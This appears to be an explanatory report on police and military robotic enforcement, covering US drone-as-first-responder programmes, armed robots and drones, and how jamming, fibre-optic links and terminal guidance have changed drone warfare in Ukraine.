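# Can Unarmed Populations Resist Robotic Enforcement with Cheap Countermeasures?

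## What is robotic enforcement, and how much of it exists?

Robotic enforcement is the use of drones, robots or automatic devices to watch, identify, penalise, disperse or harm people on behalf of an authority. Examples include a police drone that films a street and a remotely fired tear-gas launcher above a refugee camp. The oldest form is automated enforcement, which for decades has used fixed devices, such as speed cameras and number-plate readers, to detect offences or wanted vehicles. Police drones and ground robots are newer, and their numbers in the United States have grown very fast since 2023.

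Authorities have always needed people to enforce their orders. Unarmed movements have often depended on defection, when soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out orders or change sides. If machines, which do not defect, replace police and soldiers, can unarmed people still resist?

Unarmed people might resist enforcing machines with countermeasures, meaning anything they do to make a machine fail, miss its target or withdraw. Some that armies and researchers have tried are cheap. Whether they are cheap enough depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much one side must spend to offset what the other spends. Here the machine is the offence and the countermeasure is the defence, though police would probably reverse those labels.

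### What an enforcing machine needs

Lawyers disagree about what counts as a robot. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) defines one broadly as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and then acts. This definition covers piloted drones as well as self-driving cars, and its three functions are a convenient way to analyze an enforcement machine.

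The machine needs cameras, thermal imagers, microphones or radar to sense its surroundings, and software that can tell a person from a lamp post or read a number plate. A mobile machine usually also needs to know its own position, most often from satellite signals. The machine needs a tool to act with, which may be just a loudspeaker. Unless it runs alone, it also needs a control link, the radio or cable connection that carries an operator's commands and the machine's video. Somebody has to keep it powered and maintained, which includes charging the batteries, replacing the rotors and updating the software.

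Four kinds of countermeasure recur in the evidence.

Jamming covers a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. It can cut a radio control link or block the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, but it does not affect a cable or a camera.

Spoofing means sending a receiver a false signal that it processes as real. The usual target is satellite navigation, and a spoofed machine may head to the wrong place without any sign of a fault.

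A decoy is an object meant to be mistaken for a real target. It can deceive human operators as well as software, and it is of some use to its owner even if it only wastes the other side's time.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make image-recognition software miss or misjudge an object. It exploits quirks in the software, so it rarely deceives a person looking at the picture.

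Researchers test such patches in white-box conditions, where the attacker knows the model's inner workings, and in black-box conditions, where the attacker does not. A demonstrator would almost never know how a police drone's model works, so black-box results matter more here.

| What the machine needs | What it is for | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Seeing and hearing people | Darkness, glare, bad weather, anything that blocks the view |
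| Position | Reaching a place and staying there | Jamming or spoofing of satellite signals |
| Control link | The operator's commands and live video | Jamming, if the link is radio |
| Recognition software | Picking out people, faces and number plates | Adversarial patches and decoys |
| Power and upkeep | Staying in service | Damage, wear, technicians or suppliers who stop work |
| Means of acting | Warning, fining, gassing, shooting | Shelter from force; for a fine, refusal to pay or a challenge in court |

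Machines also fail without interference. Isaacs and colleagues mention signal problems, collisions with cyclists and drones that have fallen on people's heads. A drone crash over a crowd is therefore weak evidence that the crowd brought the drone down.

### From remote control to autonomy

Autonomy is the share of sensing, deciding and moving that a machine does without a human operator. Isaacs and colleagues borrow a scale of autonomy from research on how people and robots work together.

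The lowest level of autonomy is teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine from a distance and makes every decision. Most bomb-disposal robots work this way, as does the typical first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap drone whose operator sees through its camera. If the radio link fails, the operator loses both the picture and the controls. But a trained person is watching the video the whole time, and a printed pattern on a shirt will not make that person overlook the wearer.

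In assisted teleoperation, software handles small parts of the work. The machine may stop before a wall even if the operator is steering into it, or close its gripper around an object by itself. This mostly removes the weakness of clumsy piloting, but the machine depends on its link to the operator as much as before.

Under supervisory control, the operator sets a destination and the machine travels there by itself, while the operator watches and can override it. One person can supervise several machines, and losing the control signal for a few seconds need not end the flight. However, a drone flying this way needs a satellite signal or some substitute to determine its position, whereas a human pilot who loses the satellite signal can steer by a landmark such as a church tower.

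With executive control, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a car park overnight, and the machine works out the rest. Jamming the link may then do little more than delay the footage to headquarters. But nobody is checking the video continuously, so a mistake by the recognition software can go uncorrected. Patches and decoys are therefore potentially more useful at this level than at any lower one.

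In enforcement, full autonomy would mean that the machine also chooses whom to act against and then acts. It would have no operator for a jammer to cut off, and none who might hesitate or recognize a plywood decoy. It would still need working sensors, a way to determine its position, power and maintenance, and someone would still have to decide to deploy it.

Some weapons operate autonomously for only a few seconds. Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its flight without an operator, typically after a person has picked the target. The drone can therefore stay on course if it loses its radio signal near the target, where jamming tends to be strongest, but it still depends on the radio link for the rest of the flight.

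The same machine can also operate at different levels of autonomy depending on the task. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a robot that an officer drives by hand on one job and that patrols unsupervised on the next. The word "autonomous" in a brochure or headline therefore means little unless the reader knows which task it describes.

### Police drones in the United States

The best public data concern American "drone as first responder" programmes. A drone sits in a dock, often on the roof of a municipal building. When an emergency call comes in, it flies to the address and streams video to officers still on their way. Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018, and by 2023 its drones had responded to more than 16,000 calls.

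For years, federal aviation rules limited the remote use of police drones, because an operator normally has to keep a drone in sight and so can't fly it from a desk to a call across town. In July 2023, at least 1,400 American police departments had drones, but only 15 had permission to fly them beyond the operator's sight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police drones could soon crisscross the skies* (2023).

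The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then streamlined its waivers in April 2025. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received one, according to a list that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes much police surveillance, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. An FAA representative said the agency had issued 976 waivers in the seven years up to April 2025, so it issued more in the next ten months than in those seven years. The list includes fire departments, but the vast majority of recipients are law-enforcement agencies (Ludwig, 2026, *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*).

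Some agencies that hold a waiver have not launched a drone programme, but many have. Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* lists Los Angeles, New York, Dallas, Denver, Las Vegas and Baltimore among the cities that have started programmes or announced plans to. Arizona's two largest cities, Phoenix and Tucson, launched theirs at the start of December 2026. O'Kelley (2026) reported the Phoenix launch in *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program*, and FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) covered Tucson's.

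Smaller places give a better idea of the workload. *Sterling Heights police take emergency response to the sky* (Sery, 2026) reported in October that Sterling Heights, a suburb of Detroit, flew about 150 drone missions from three launch points in roughly its first month, at a cost of close to $150,000 for the first year. Police in neighboring Warren, which began in March, had counted more than 5,000 flights by then. That is over twenty a day, so drones have become routine equipment in Warren at least.

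Most of these drone programmes use supervisory control, in which software does much of the flying and people decide where the drone goes and what to do about what it films. Some are closer to plain remote piloting. Ludwig's headline calls the drones autonomous without qualification, but the June 2026 version of the New Orleans Police Department's drone manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), uses the term "semi-autonomous" and gives a licensed remote pilot final authority over each flight. In Sterling Heights, a coordinator controls the drone's movement once it is in the air. EFF describes a shift towards software that flies the route by itself, which allows one operator to handle several drones at once.

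The drones also increasingly overlap with automated enforcement. Flock Safety, a company best known for number-plate readers, found a way in 2025 to make its drones read plates too, which EFF notes takes very little extra software. Unlike a fixed camera, a drone that reads plates can also follow a car home.

### Robots on the ground

The clearest case of a machine doing police work by itself is a modest one from China. Since May 2026, SUPCON Information, a technology firm in Hangzhou, has put 1.88-metre-tall wheeled traffic robots at intersections in the city. They detect riders without helmets, cars over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, and respond with a spoken warning. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, they run from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, moving between fixed positions,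 while traffic police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. About eight cities had nearly 50 of the robots in August, and the firm expected close to 200 by the end of the year.

They carry no weapon and cannot arrest anyone. SUPCON credits them with 170,000 warnings and a fall of more than 40 per cent in some offences, but Reuters could not verify these figures. The company says its software recognises violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but concedes that strong sun, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the cameras and radar. If one warning in twenty were wrong, 8,500 would have been mistaken. That error rate matters little when the penalty is a polite reminder, but it would be hard to defend in a machine that issued fines and impossible to defend in one that fired anything.

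Other governments have given robots similarly narrow jobs. Isaacs and colleagues mention Singapore, where police tried using patrol robots to curb smoking in prohibited areas, and Tunisia, where police used them to enforce a pandemic curfew. American cities and universities have hired Knightscope patrol robots, which roam a set area with thermal cameras and license plate readers.

### Machines that use force

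Force is rarer, and in the best-documented cases a person has been at the controls.

In July 2016, after negotiations with a gunman broke down, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the gunman and killed him. It remains the standard American example of a police killing by robot. Officers improvised the method, made the decision to kill and carried it out themselves, using the robot to keep their distance.

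The best-known case of 2026 was also improvised. On 18 June, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where a wanted parolee was hiding. Witnesses had reportedly seen him with a gun earlier, and he did not respond to negotiators. A drone found him in a corner of the garage holding a knife, and deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports that they fixed a strong magnet to a drone, flew it up to his hand and pulled the knife away. They learned only afterwards that he was in an altered state of consciousness and had not set an ambush, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). Deputies sent in a robot dog to clear debris and then a live police dog, which bit him, leaving a minor wound that needed treatment.

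The sheriff's office called this a nationwide first, which can be true only of drones, since a ground robot helped deputies in Los Angeles County disarm a barricaded man in 2016. The Sacramento aircraft was a $999 FPV drone that its maker sells to hobbyists (DroneXL, 2026), and a deputy flew it by hand. A police force can therefore use a machine to make physical contact with someone without a specialised robot or any autonomy, as long as it has a skilled pilot, a working radio link and nobody inside the building who interferes.

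Whether American police will put weapons on drones is less settled. The New Orleans manual of February 2024 ruled it out. A new version that appeared on the department's website in June 2026 barred weapons only "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police" (paragraph 47). It also forbade using "any specialized weapons" from a drone against people at a protest, but a captain could approve departures from the manual's procedures. Eye on Surveillance, a local activist group, noticed the new wording and began calling council members. By 1 July the department had posted a third version that banned "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind" outright. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that the police called the June text an early draft and said they would not arm drones, but did not explain how a draft came to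 be on the public website.

No one armed a drone in New Orleans, so the episode shows only what a department was willing to put in writing. It fits with other moves that year. Skydio, which supplies New Orleans and many other American forces, had promised in 2020 to keep weapons off its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming them. EFF read this as a sign that Skydio would not restrict other customers either. That goes further than Bry's statement, which answered a question about the military. Schools in three states were also due to receive drones that find an attacker and fire pepper spray, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. Axon, the company that makes the Taser, had paused a plan for Taser drones in schools a few years earlier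 after a public outcry.

Governments outside the United States have gone further. In 2022 Israel mounted remote-controlled guns over a crowded Palestinian refugee camp and in the city of Hebron, both in the occupied West Bank. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. Software helps aim them by tracking targets (Ynetnews, *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*), but soldiers in a guard tower decide when to fire and press a button to do so (Los Angeles Times, 2022). On the scale above, this is assisted teleoperation. The army described the system as a test. Police abroad have also fitted robots with pepper spray and paintballs, and some forces have dropped tear gas on crowds from drones.

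Haiti is by far the deadliest case. Since March 2025 its security forces, with help from the contractor Vectus Global, have attacked criminal gangs with quadcopters carrying explosives, often in densely populated parts of the capital (The Express Tribune, *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs*, 2026). Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 dead in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. The dead included at least 43 adults who apparently belonged to no criminal group, and 17 children (Hürriyet Daily News, *Civilians killed by Haiti gov't drone strikes*). The gangs are heavily armed and control most of the capital, so this is closer to a civil war than to crowd control, but the state is still using the drones against its own population. Haiti is also one of the poorest states in the world, which shows that cost will not stop a government that wants such drones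 from getting them.

| System | What software does | What a person does | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US first-responder drones | Much of the flying, in some programmes | Sends, supervises or steers the drone | Filming |
| Hangzhou traffic robots, 2026 | Moving, detecting offences, warning | Monitors and dispatches | Spoken warnings |
| Sacramento drone, 2026 | At most helps to keep the drone steady | Flies it by hand | Took a knife from a man |
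| Dallas robot, 2016 | Little or nothing | Drives it and sets off the charge | Killed a gunman |
| West Bank guns, 2022 | Tracks targets | Presses the button | Gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets |

As of December 2026, police machines that can hurt people are usually controlled remotely by a person. The machines that used force in Dallas, Sacramento and the West Bank all depended on an operator, and the most independent machine in the table can only talk. That could change quickly, because the parts already exist separately and combining them mostly requires software and permission.

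### The argument over police drones

The police's first argument for robots is safety. A robot can enter a building ahead of officers, so if a suspect inside has a gun, he shoots at a machine instead of a person. An operator who is in no danger can also wait before acting. In Chula Vista, a caller reported a man waving a gun. The drone operator saw that the object was a cigarette lighter, so officers knew the man was unarmed before they arrived.

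In Chula Vista, drones reach life-threatening calls in an average of 3.9 minutes and patrol cars in 6.3, according to the city's own records, cited by Isaacs and colleagues. For less urgent calls the averages are 6.2 and 10.5 minutes. Oceanside, another Californian city, found that its pilot programme halved response times to top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026), and Tucson expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes. An earlier drone lets police see the scene sooner, but it cannot stop bleeding or separate two people who are fighting, so help does not necessarily come sooner by as much.

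The stronger evidence may be that Chula Vista's operators closed nearly a quarter of their calls without sending anyone. That spares some people an unnecessary encounter with armed police. It also saves officers' time, which short-staffed departments care about a great deal. "You don't pay overtime to drones," the head of a New Orleans crime commission told Kasakove (2026).

Civil-liberties groups object first to the filming. A drone can film back gardens and through windows from too far away for anyone to notice it. EFF reports that leaked footage from San Francisco's police showed how easily a drone could watch innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. Police tend to justify the programmes by citing shootings and car crashes, but when the magazine Government Technology analysed Chula Vista's flights, it found many that concerned homeless people, mental-health worries and loud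 music. Isaacs and colleagues add that police may fly drones most over poor and non-white districts, where they have also concentrated earlier surveillance tools, and that machines that catch every minor offence would fully enforce laws that legislators never expected to be enforced that way.

Proponents expect officers to make calmer decisions about force when they operate a robot from a distance, while critics expect the distance to make force easier to use. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, warns that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, similarly told 404 Media that using force would be much easier emotionally for an officer who only had to press a button. Isaacs and colleagues accept that either could happen and ask for more study, but American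 police have used robots for force so rarely that there are hardly any cases to study yet.

The evidence of benefit is also problematic because most of it comes from police departments and vendors. Knightscope claimed that its patrol robots in Huntington Park, California, cut crime reports by 46 per cent and raised arrests by 27 per cent. The police chief there admitted that he could point to few arrests that resulted from their use, though he said a robot had helped police investigate people who tipped it over.

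The law has settled little of this. San Francisco stopped its police from killing by robot in 2022, and an FAA rule forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon. Guariglia (2026) therefore slightly overstated the gap on 30 November when he wrote, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from police who enforce with armed drones and robots. In July he had himself doubted, because of the FAA rule, that an armed police drone could be legal. But the FAA regulates only aircraft, so the rule does not cover robots on wheels or legs, and the agency has spent the past two years loosening its other limits on police drones. The remaining checks are local. In New Orleans, the July manual that banned weapons also dropped a quarterly internal review of drone use, and in August the city council voted unanimously to make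 the police report their flights to the council every quarter.

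## What did jamming do to drones in Ukraine, and why does it now do less?

Most police drones depend on a radio control link, as did nearly every small drone used in the first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022. No other conflict has tested jamming against drones on anything like the same scale. The jammers in Ukraine were soldiers, often using transmitters mounted on vehicles, so unarmed people would probably achieve less.

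Jamming worked very well in 2023 and early 2024. Drone makers then found ways around it. By late 2026, jamming still stopped some drones but no longer protected anyone reliably.

### How a jammer defeats a radio link

A radio-steered drone receives commands from its operator on one channel and sends video back on another. A jammer blocks a channel by transmitting a stronger signal on it. The drone then crashes or, if it has an automatic return function, flies home, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* explains.

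Whether jamming works depends on how strong the jammer's and the operator's signals are at the drone's receiver, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is 5 kilometres from its operator and 250 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is twenty times closer and its signal arrives 400 times stronger. Jammers in trenches and on vehicles therefore protect a small circle well, typically 200 to 300 metres in radius, and an attacking drone is most likely to lose its link in the last seconds of its flight. A jammer that has to cover several channels divides its power among them, which shrinks the circle.

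Video is the weaker channel because it carries far more data. Commands are a few numbers for the positions of the pilot's sticks, and a narrow signal that jumps between frequencies can carry them even if some get lost. Video needs a broader and steadier signal. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, where engineers explained that older, analogue video is easy to detect and overpower. One engineer said the Russians blind the pilot by filling the picture with static, rather than trying to seize control of the drone. FPV pilots see only that picture, through goggles, as War on the Rocks describes, so losing it makes the drone useless even if it still obeys every command.

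Jamming also takes more skill than it might seem. A consultant for Come Back Alive, a charity that equips Ukrainian troops, told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers misuse most of their jammers or harm their own units with them, for example by jamming their own drones. Some units hid the antennas in metal boxes, which made the devices useless. Untrained civilians would presumably do worse, and they would also face laws against jamming.

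### How many drones failed

Jamming arrived quickly, according to Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian brigade's electronic warfare company and whose account Euromaidan Press summarises in *Jamming no longer works*. In late 2022 his unit met hardly any, and one small camera drone survived for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved to another part of the front and lost three such drones within two weeks. Soon afterwards, near Bakhmut, drones often did not return from their first flight.

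The first widely quoted estimate of drone losses comes from *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report by Watling and Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month, a figure that covers drones of every kind and losses from every cause. According to UAS Vision, the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. The report also found at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front.

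*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 report by Watling and Reynolds, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilot. The report followed visits to Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025, and Watling and Reynolds describe it as a series of field notes, not an academic study. Ukrainian pilots told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that cheap FPV missions mostly succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots managed only 30 to 50 per cent. Kateryna Bondar reports these figures in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

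None of these estimates separates jamming from other causes of drone failure, such as pilot error, hills that block the signal, bad weather and the difficulty of hitting a moving vehicle. RUSI's figure of 60 to 80 per cent therefore includes failures from all causes, though people often quote it as the share of drones that jamming stopped.

There is no comparable public estimate of failures for 2026, only counts of successes. Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January that FPV and bomber drones had made 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month that year. Together, these figures imply at most about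 one hit for every three drones.

The true rate for FPV drones is probably lower, because bomber drones can fly many missions and score a hit on each. Military Times (2026) explains that units also earn points for every confirmed hit and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a good reason to film successes but no reason to count failures. Molloy's consumption figures also seem unreliable. They put Ukrainian use in 2024 at about 10,000 drones a month, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered that year.

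Even a high failure rate does not stop an attacker with enough drones. If each drone has a 30 per cent chance of hitting, five have an 83 per cent chance of at least one hit. That assumes they fail independently, and a good jammer would stop all five. But drones are cheap enough for armies to keep trying. In December 2023, 11 FPV drones struck one position held by Shutyi's brigade in a single day. By September 2026 Fedorov, who had left office, put drones' share of all battlefield strikes at 95 per cent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

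### Changing frequencies

Drone makers first responded to jamming by changing frequencies. In 2023 drones used a few standard frequencies, which a simple jammer could cover. Early in 2024 Shutyi's drivers reported that enemy drones were falling in front of their pickups. By spring a jammer for the usual band was no longer enough. By summer a vehicle needed four or five transmitter modules, and by autumn it needed seven.

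Infantry could barely carry such a kit, and a pickup's generator could not power it without extra batteries. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a trench jammer weighs 20 to 50 kilograms and also needs a generator and fuel, which somebody has to bring to the front. The drone maker may need only a different part or a software update to change frequency. This gives the drone maker the advantage, because the defender has to cover every frequency in use to stop a drone that needs only one free frequency.

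The head of electronic warfare in another Ukrainian brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that after his team was hit by a drone they could not jam, they examined its chip, worked out which frequencies the Russians could switch to next and ordered jammers for those in advance. They could not get enough jammers for all their needs. One of Molloy's interviewees said that the technology changes from week to week, which leaves little time to spread lessons between units.

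Drones can also switch frequencies during a flight. Schwennesen found that Ukrainian command links that did this had proved remarkably resistant to jamming, even though their makers had adapted them from cheap civilian parts. Digital video can switch frequencies too, and is much harder to intercept than analogue video, which soldiers could watch on a portable receiver to see what an enemy drone was heading for. But digital video costs more and arrives later. A delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make a pilot miss, so analogue video still dominated at the front in January 2026, and video remained a weak point for both sides.

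Police have already benefited from some of this work. Skydio, which supplies police drones, sent Ukraine an older model that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming quickly ruined its reputation. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 trips to Ukraine and used what they learned in a new drone, the X10D. According to CSIS, the X10D resists jamming, can navigate without satellite signals, and was designed mainly for commercial and public-safety customers. A jammer that would have worked against a police drone in 2021 may therefore do little to one bought today.

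### Relays and mesh networks

A relay is a second transmitter, for example on another drone, that passes signals between the operator and the aircraft. It extends the drone's range and gets signals around terrain. A drone that flies low behind a hill loses contact with its operator even without jamming, and a relay overhead restores the link. In a mesh network, every radio passes on traffic for the others, so the connection can survive the loss of any one radio.

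Both sides now combine these methods with civilian networks. Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards, which let the operator steer or correct them over the mobile internet. Schwennesen describes relay nodes that join mobile, Wi-Fi, wired and fibre links into one chain. Some large drones, called "motherships", carry an FPV drone close to its target and release it there. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, reported that they were becoming more common.

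Relays are cheap for the range they add, but analogue video gets worse as repeaters pass it on. CSIS says relays are also not always available or reliable in a fast-moving battle. There is no public count of how many drones use them. True mesh networks seem to be the least documented response to jamming, so it is hard to say how much they have contributed.

A drone link over someone else's network also depends on the network's operator. Ukrainian crews who hunt Russian drones use Starshield, the government version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on the service reached all Ukrainian-held territory. After three days, every mission that relied on it had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*), a result that no jammer in the war has matched in published records.

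A domestic police force would have fewer such worries. Mobile networks already cover most cities, and their operators answer to the same government as the police. Anyone who jammed the network to stop a drone would also cut off the phones of the people below it.

### Fibre-optic cable

A drone controlled through a glass fibre has no radio link to jam. The fibre, about as thin as a human hair, unwinds from a spool as the drone flies and carries both commands and video. The drone sends no radio signal that could reveal its position, and it can fly down a stairwell or into a basement where a radio-steered drone would lose its signal. Soldiers used to get some respite in such places, but one told Molloy that they no longer could.

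Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, first documented Russian drones of this type on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian units had copied them a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built such a drone in 2022, but the cable was far too expensive at $1,000 for 500 metres. In January 2026 the drones' usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports give ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia is reportedly trying to reach 65.

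The spool of fibre is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less nimbly. The fibre can also catch on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly to protect their cables that Ukrainian soldiers could spot them and shoot them down with shotguns. Around the city of Pokrovsk, discarded fibre covered the ground so thickly that it wrapped around the running gear of vehicles and stopped them.

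The price of fibre has been another difficulty, because it rose and then swung by a factor of two to six, and manufacturers with fixed-price contracts could no longer be sure of delivering. Ukraine's defence ministry responded in March 2026 by letting contract prices follow the price of cable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Deliveries still rose, from about 31,000 cable drones a month in 2025, when the army received 374,000 through central contracts, to more than 86,000 a month in the first months of 2026.

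Estimates of the share of drones flown on fibre-optic cable differ widely. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) said in April that 32 per cent of Ukrainian and 24 per cent of Russian drones used cable, but gave no source. Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026) reported in September that cable drones make up 70 per cent of those the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of the Ukrainian forces and may not be typical, but the trend is clear enough. In November Russia also stepped up its use of cable on small fixed-wing attack drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

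Cable drones are immune to jamming but can still miss. Army Technology mentions reports that they miss up to 80 per cent of the time. It names no source, and the figure matches the top of RUSI's range for FPV drones in general, so it may be a garbled version of that estimate.

Fibre-optic cables suit police less well than armies. An attack drone makes a single trip and leaves its cable behind, but a police drone has to return over streets, trees and power lines, then fly again twenty minutes later. A drone hovering over one square on a tether would avoid most of these problems.

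### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot for the last 100 to 1,000 metres and steers the drone by tracking the target in the camera image. A typical jammer covers only 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can lock onto the target while the drone is still out of the jammer's range. Some drones can also hold their height, speed and direction when the signal drops, which lets them fly through a jammed area.

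One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module with a small camera and a computer for $50 to $100. Learning to use it takes less than a day, whereas learning to fly an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice. The software can usually steer a drone into a tank, but not necessarily into its weakest point.

The usual evidence for terminal guidance is Bondar's statement that it raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The CSIS report supports this with one sentence, saying that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. The report doesn't include the number of flights, mission records or a definition of success, except that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". Some of the interviewees make the guidance modules or the drones that carry them.

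The size of the gain depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. CSIS reports a rate of 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots, so a rate of 70 to 80 per cent with guidance is roughly one and a half to two and a half times as high. Armies may also have given the first guided drones to better units or sent them after easier targets. Guidance very plausibly helps a lot, because jamming and the pilot's shaking hands no longer affect the hardest part of the flight. But the fourfold gain is an impression shared by people who work with these drones, and nobody has published the measurements behind it.

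Breaking Defense built on the number regardless. In *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), it wrongly reasoned that killing power would easily rise twelvefold if half of Ukraine's drones had such guidance. If half the drones became three and a half times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, hits would a little more than double.

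Terminal guidance was rare when Bondar wrote. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000, about 0.5%, definitely had it. Bondar estimated that the army wanted it on at least half of its 2025 purchases, but no public count shows whether that happened. By mid-2026, Molloy described it as a common upgrade against jamming. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn describe a Ukrainian system that can continue on its own if its link fails after a person has chosen the target.

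### Does jamming still work?

Shutyi's account of 2025 is headlined "Jamming no longer works", and he has good reason to be pessimistic. In Russia's Kursk region that winter, drones controlled by cable overwhelmed Ukrainian supply routes, and Ukrainian forces had no way to counter them. By spring, Russian FPV drones were reaching 10 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines, up from 3 kilometres a few months before.

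But many drones still fly by radio. Ukrainska Pravda reported in August 2025 that radio-controlled FPV drones remained widespread and that infantry were still asking for jammers. A soldier told Molloy that they "haven't lost relevance". If StrategyPage's shares are about right, two thirds of Ukrainian drones and three quarters of Russian ones had no cable in spring 2026. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, the deputy director of a Ukrainian company that makes jammers, says that electronic warfare "isn't losing" and that the army only has too few devices and deploys them too slowly. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the shortage is real. Another manufacturer estimated that a dense network along the whole front would cost about $120 million, and it had raised a tenth of that.

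The two positions are closer than the headline suggests. Shutyi himself expects jammers to remain useful in the way a helmet is, which may save a soldier's life but guarantees nothing. He thinks a simple combination of antenna, jammer and battery no longer works as well as it once did, and that seems right. Jamming used to protect against most drones, but is now a partial defence against those that still use a vulnerable radio link.

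Jamming has also become more dangerous to use. A jammer is a powerful transmitter, so the enemy can locate it. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that Russian forces increasingly use drones to track down Ukrainian jamming positions, and a later account by Forces News names a specialised Russian unit that hunts both jammers and drone pilots. A soldier told Molloy that his own side often sends one drone to find and destroy the jammer before the rest follow. Police could exploit the same weakness without explosives by locating the transmitter and arresting whoever was holding it.

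### Nets, guns and interceptors

As jamming became less effective, soldiers went back to stopping drones physically. Nets are the simplest method. By early 2025 Russian drones were systematically attacking Ukrainian supply routes along the whole front, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Ukraine has since hung nets to catch drones approaching its key supply roads, and Horowitz and colleagues add that troops increasingly move at night, in bad weather or under trees, where they are harder to spot from drones. Nets work equally well whether a drone is controlled by radio, controlled by cable or guides itself. However, they protect only the places where they hang and don't prevent surveillance by cameras overhead.

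Soldiers also want hunting shotguns. One told Molloy that hitting a small drone with an assault rifle is nearly impossible when it is 300 metres away and moving at 60 kilometres an hour. A shotgun's spread of pellets is more likely to hit, but only at short range, when the drone has almost arrived.

Unarmed civilians near the front face the same drones. ISW compiled a sample of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025 and cautions that many others probably went unreported. Even when a well-equipped army is nearby, its jammers do not reliably stop an authority that is willing to use such weapons against unarmed people.

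Interceptors, small drones that ram other drones or explode beside them, have grown fastest. Ukrainian soldiers first brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024, which many of their colleagues had thought impossible. An interceptor costs between $1,000 and $5,000, whereas an air-defence missile can cost millions. The main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that costs about $35,000 and that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. It navigates largely by satellite. By Molloy's account, Ukraine was stopping 92 per cent of Shaheds in May 2026 with a combination of interceptors, guns, missiles and electronic warfare.

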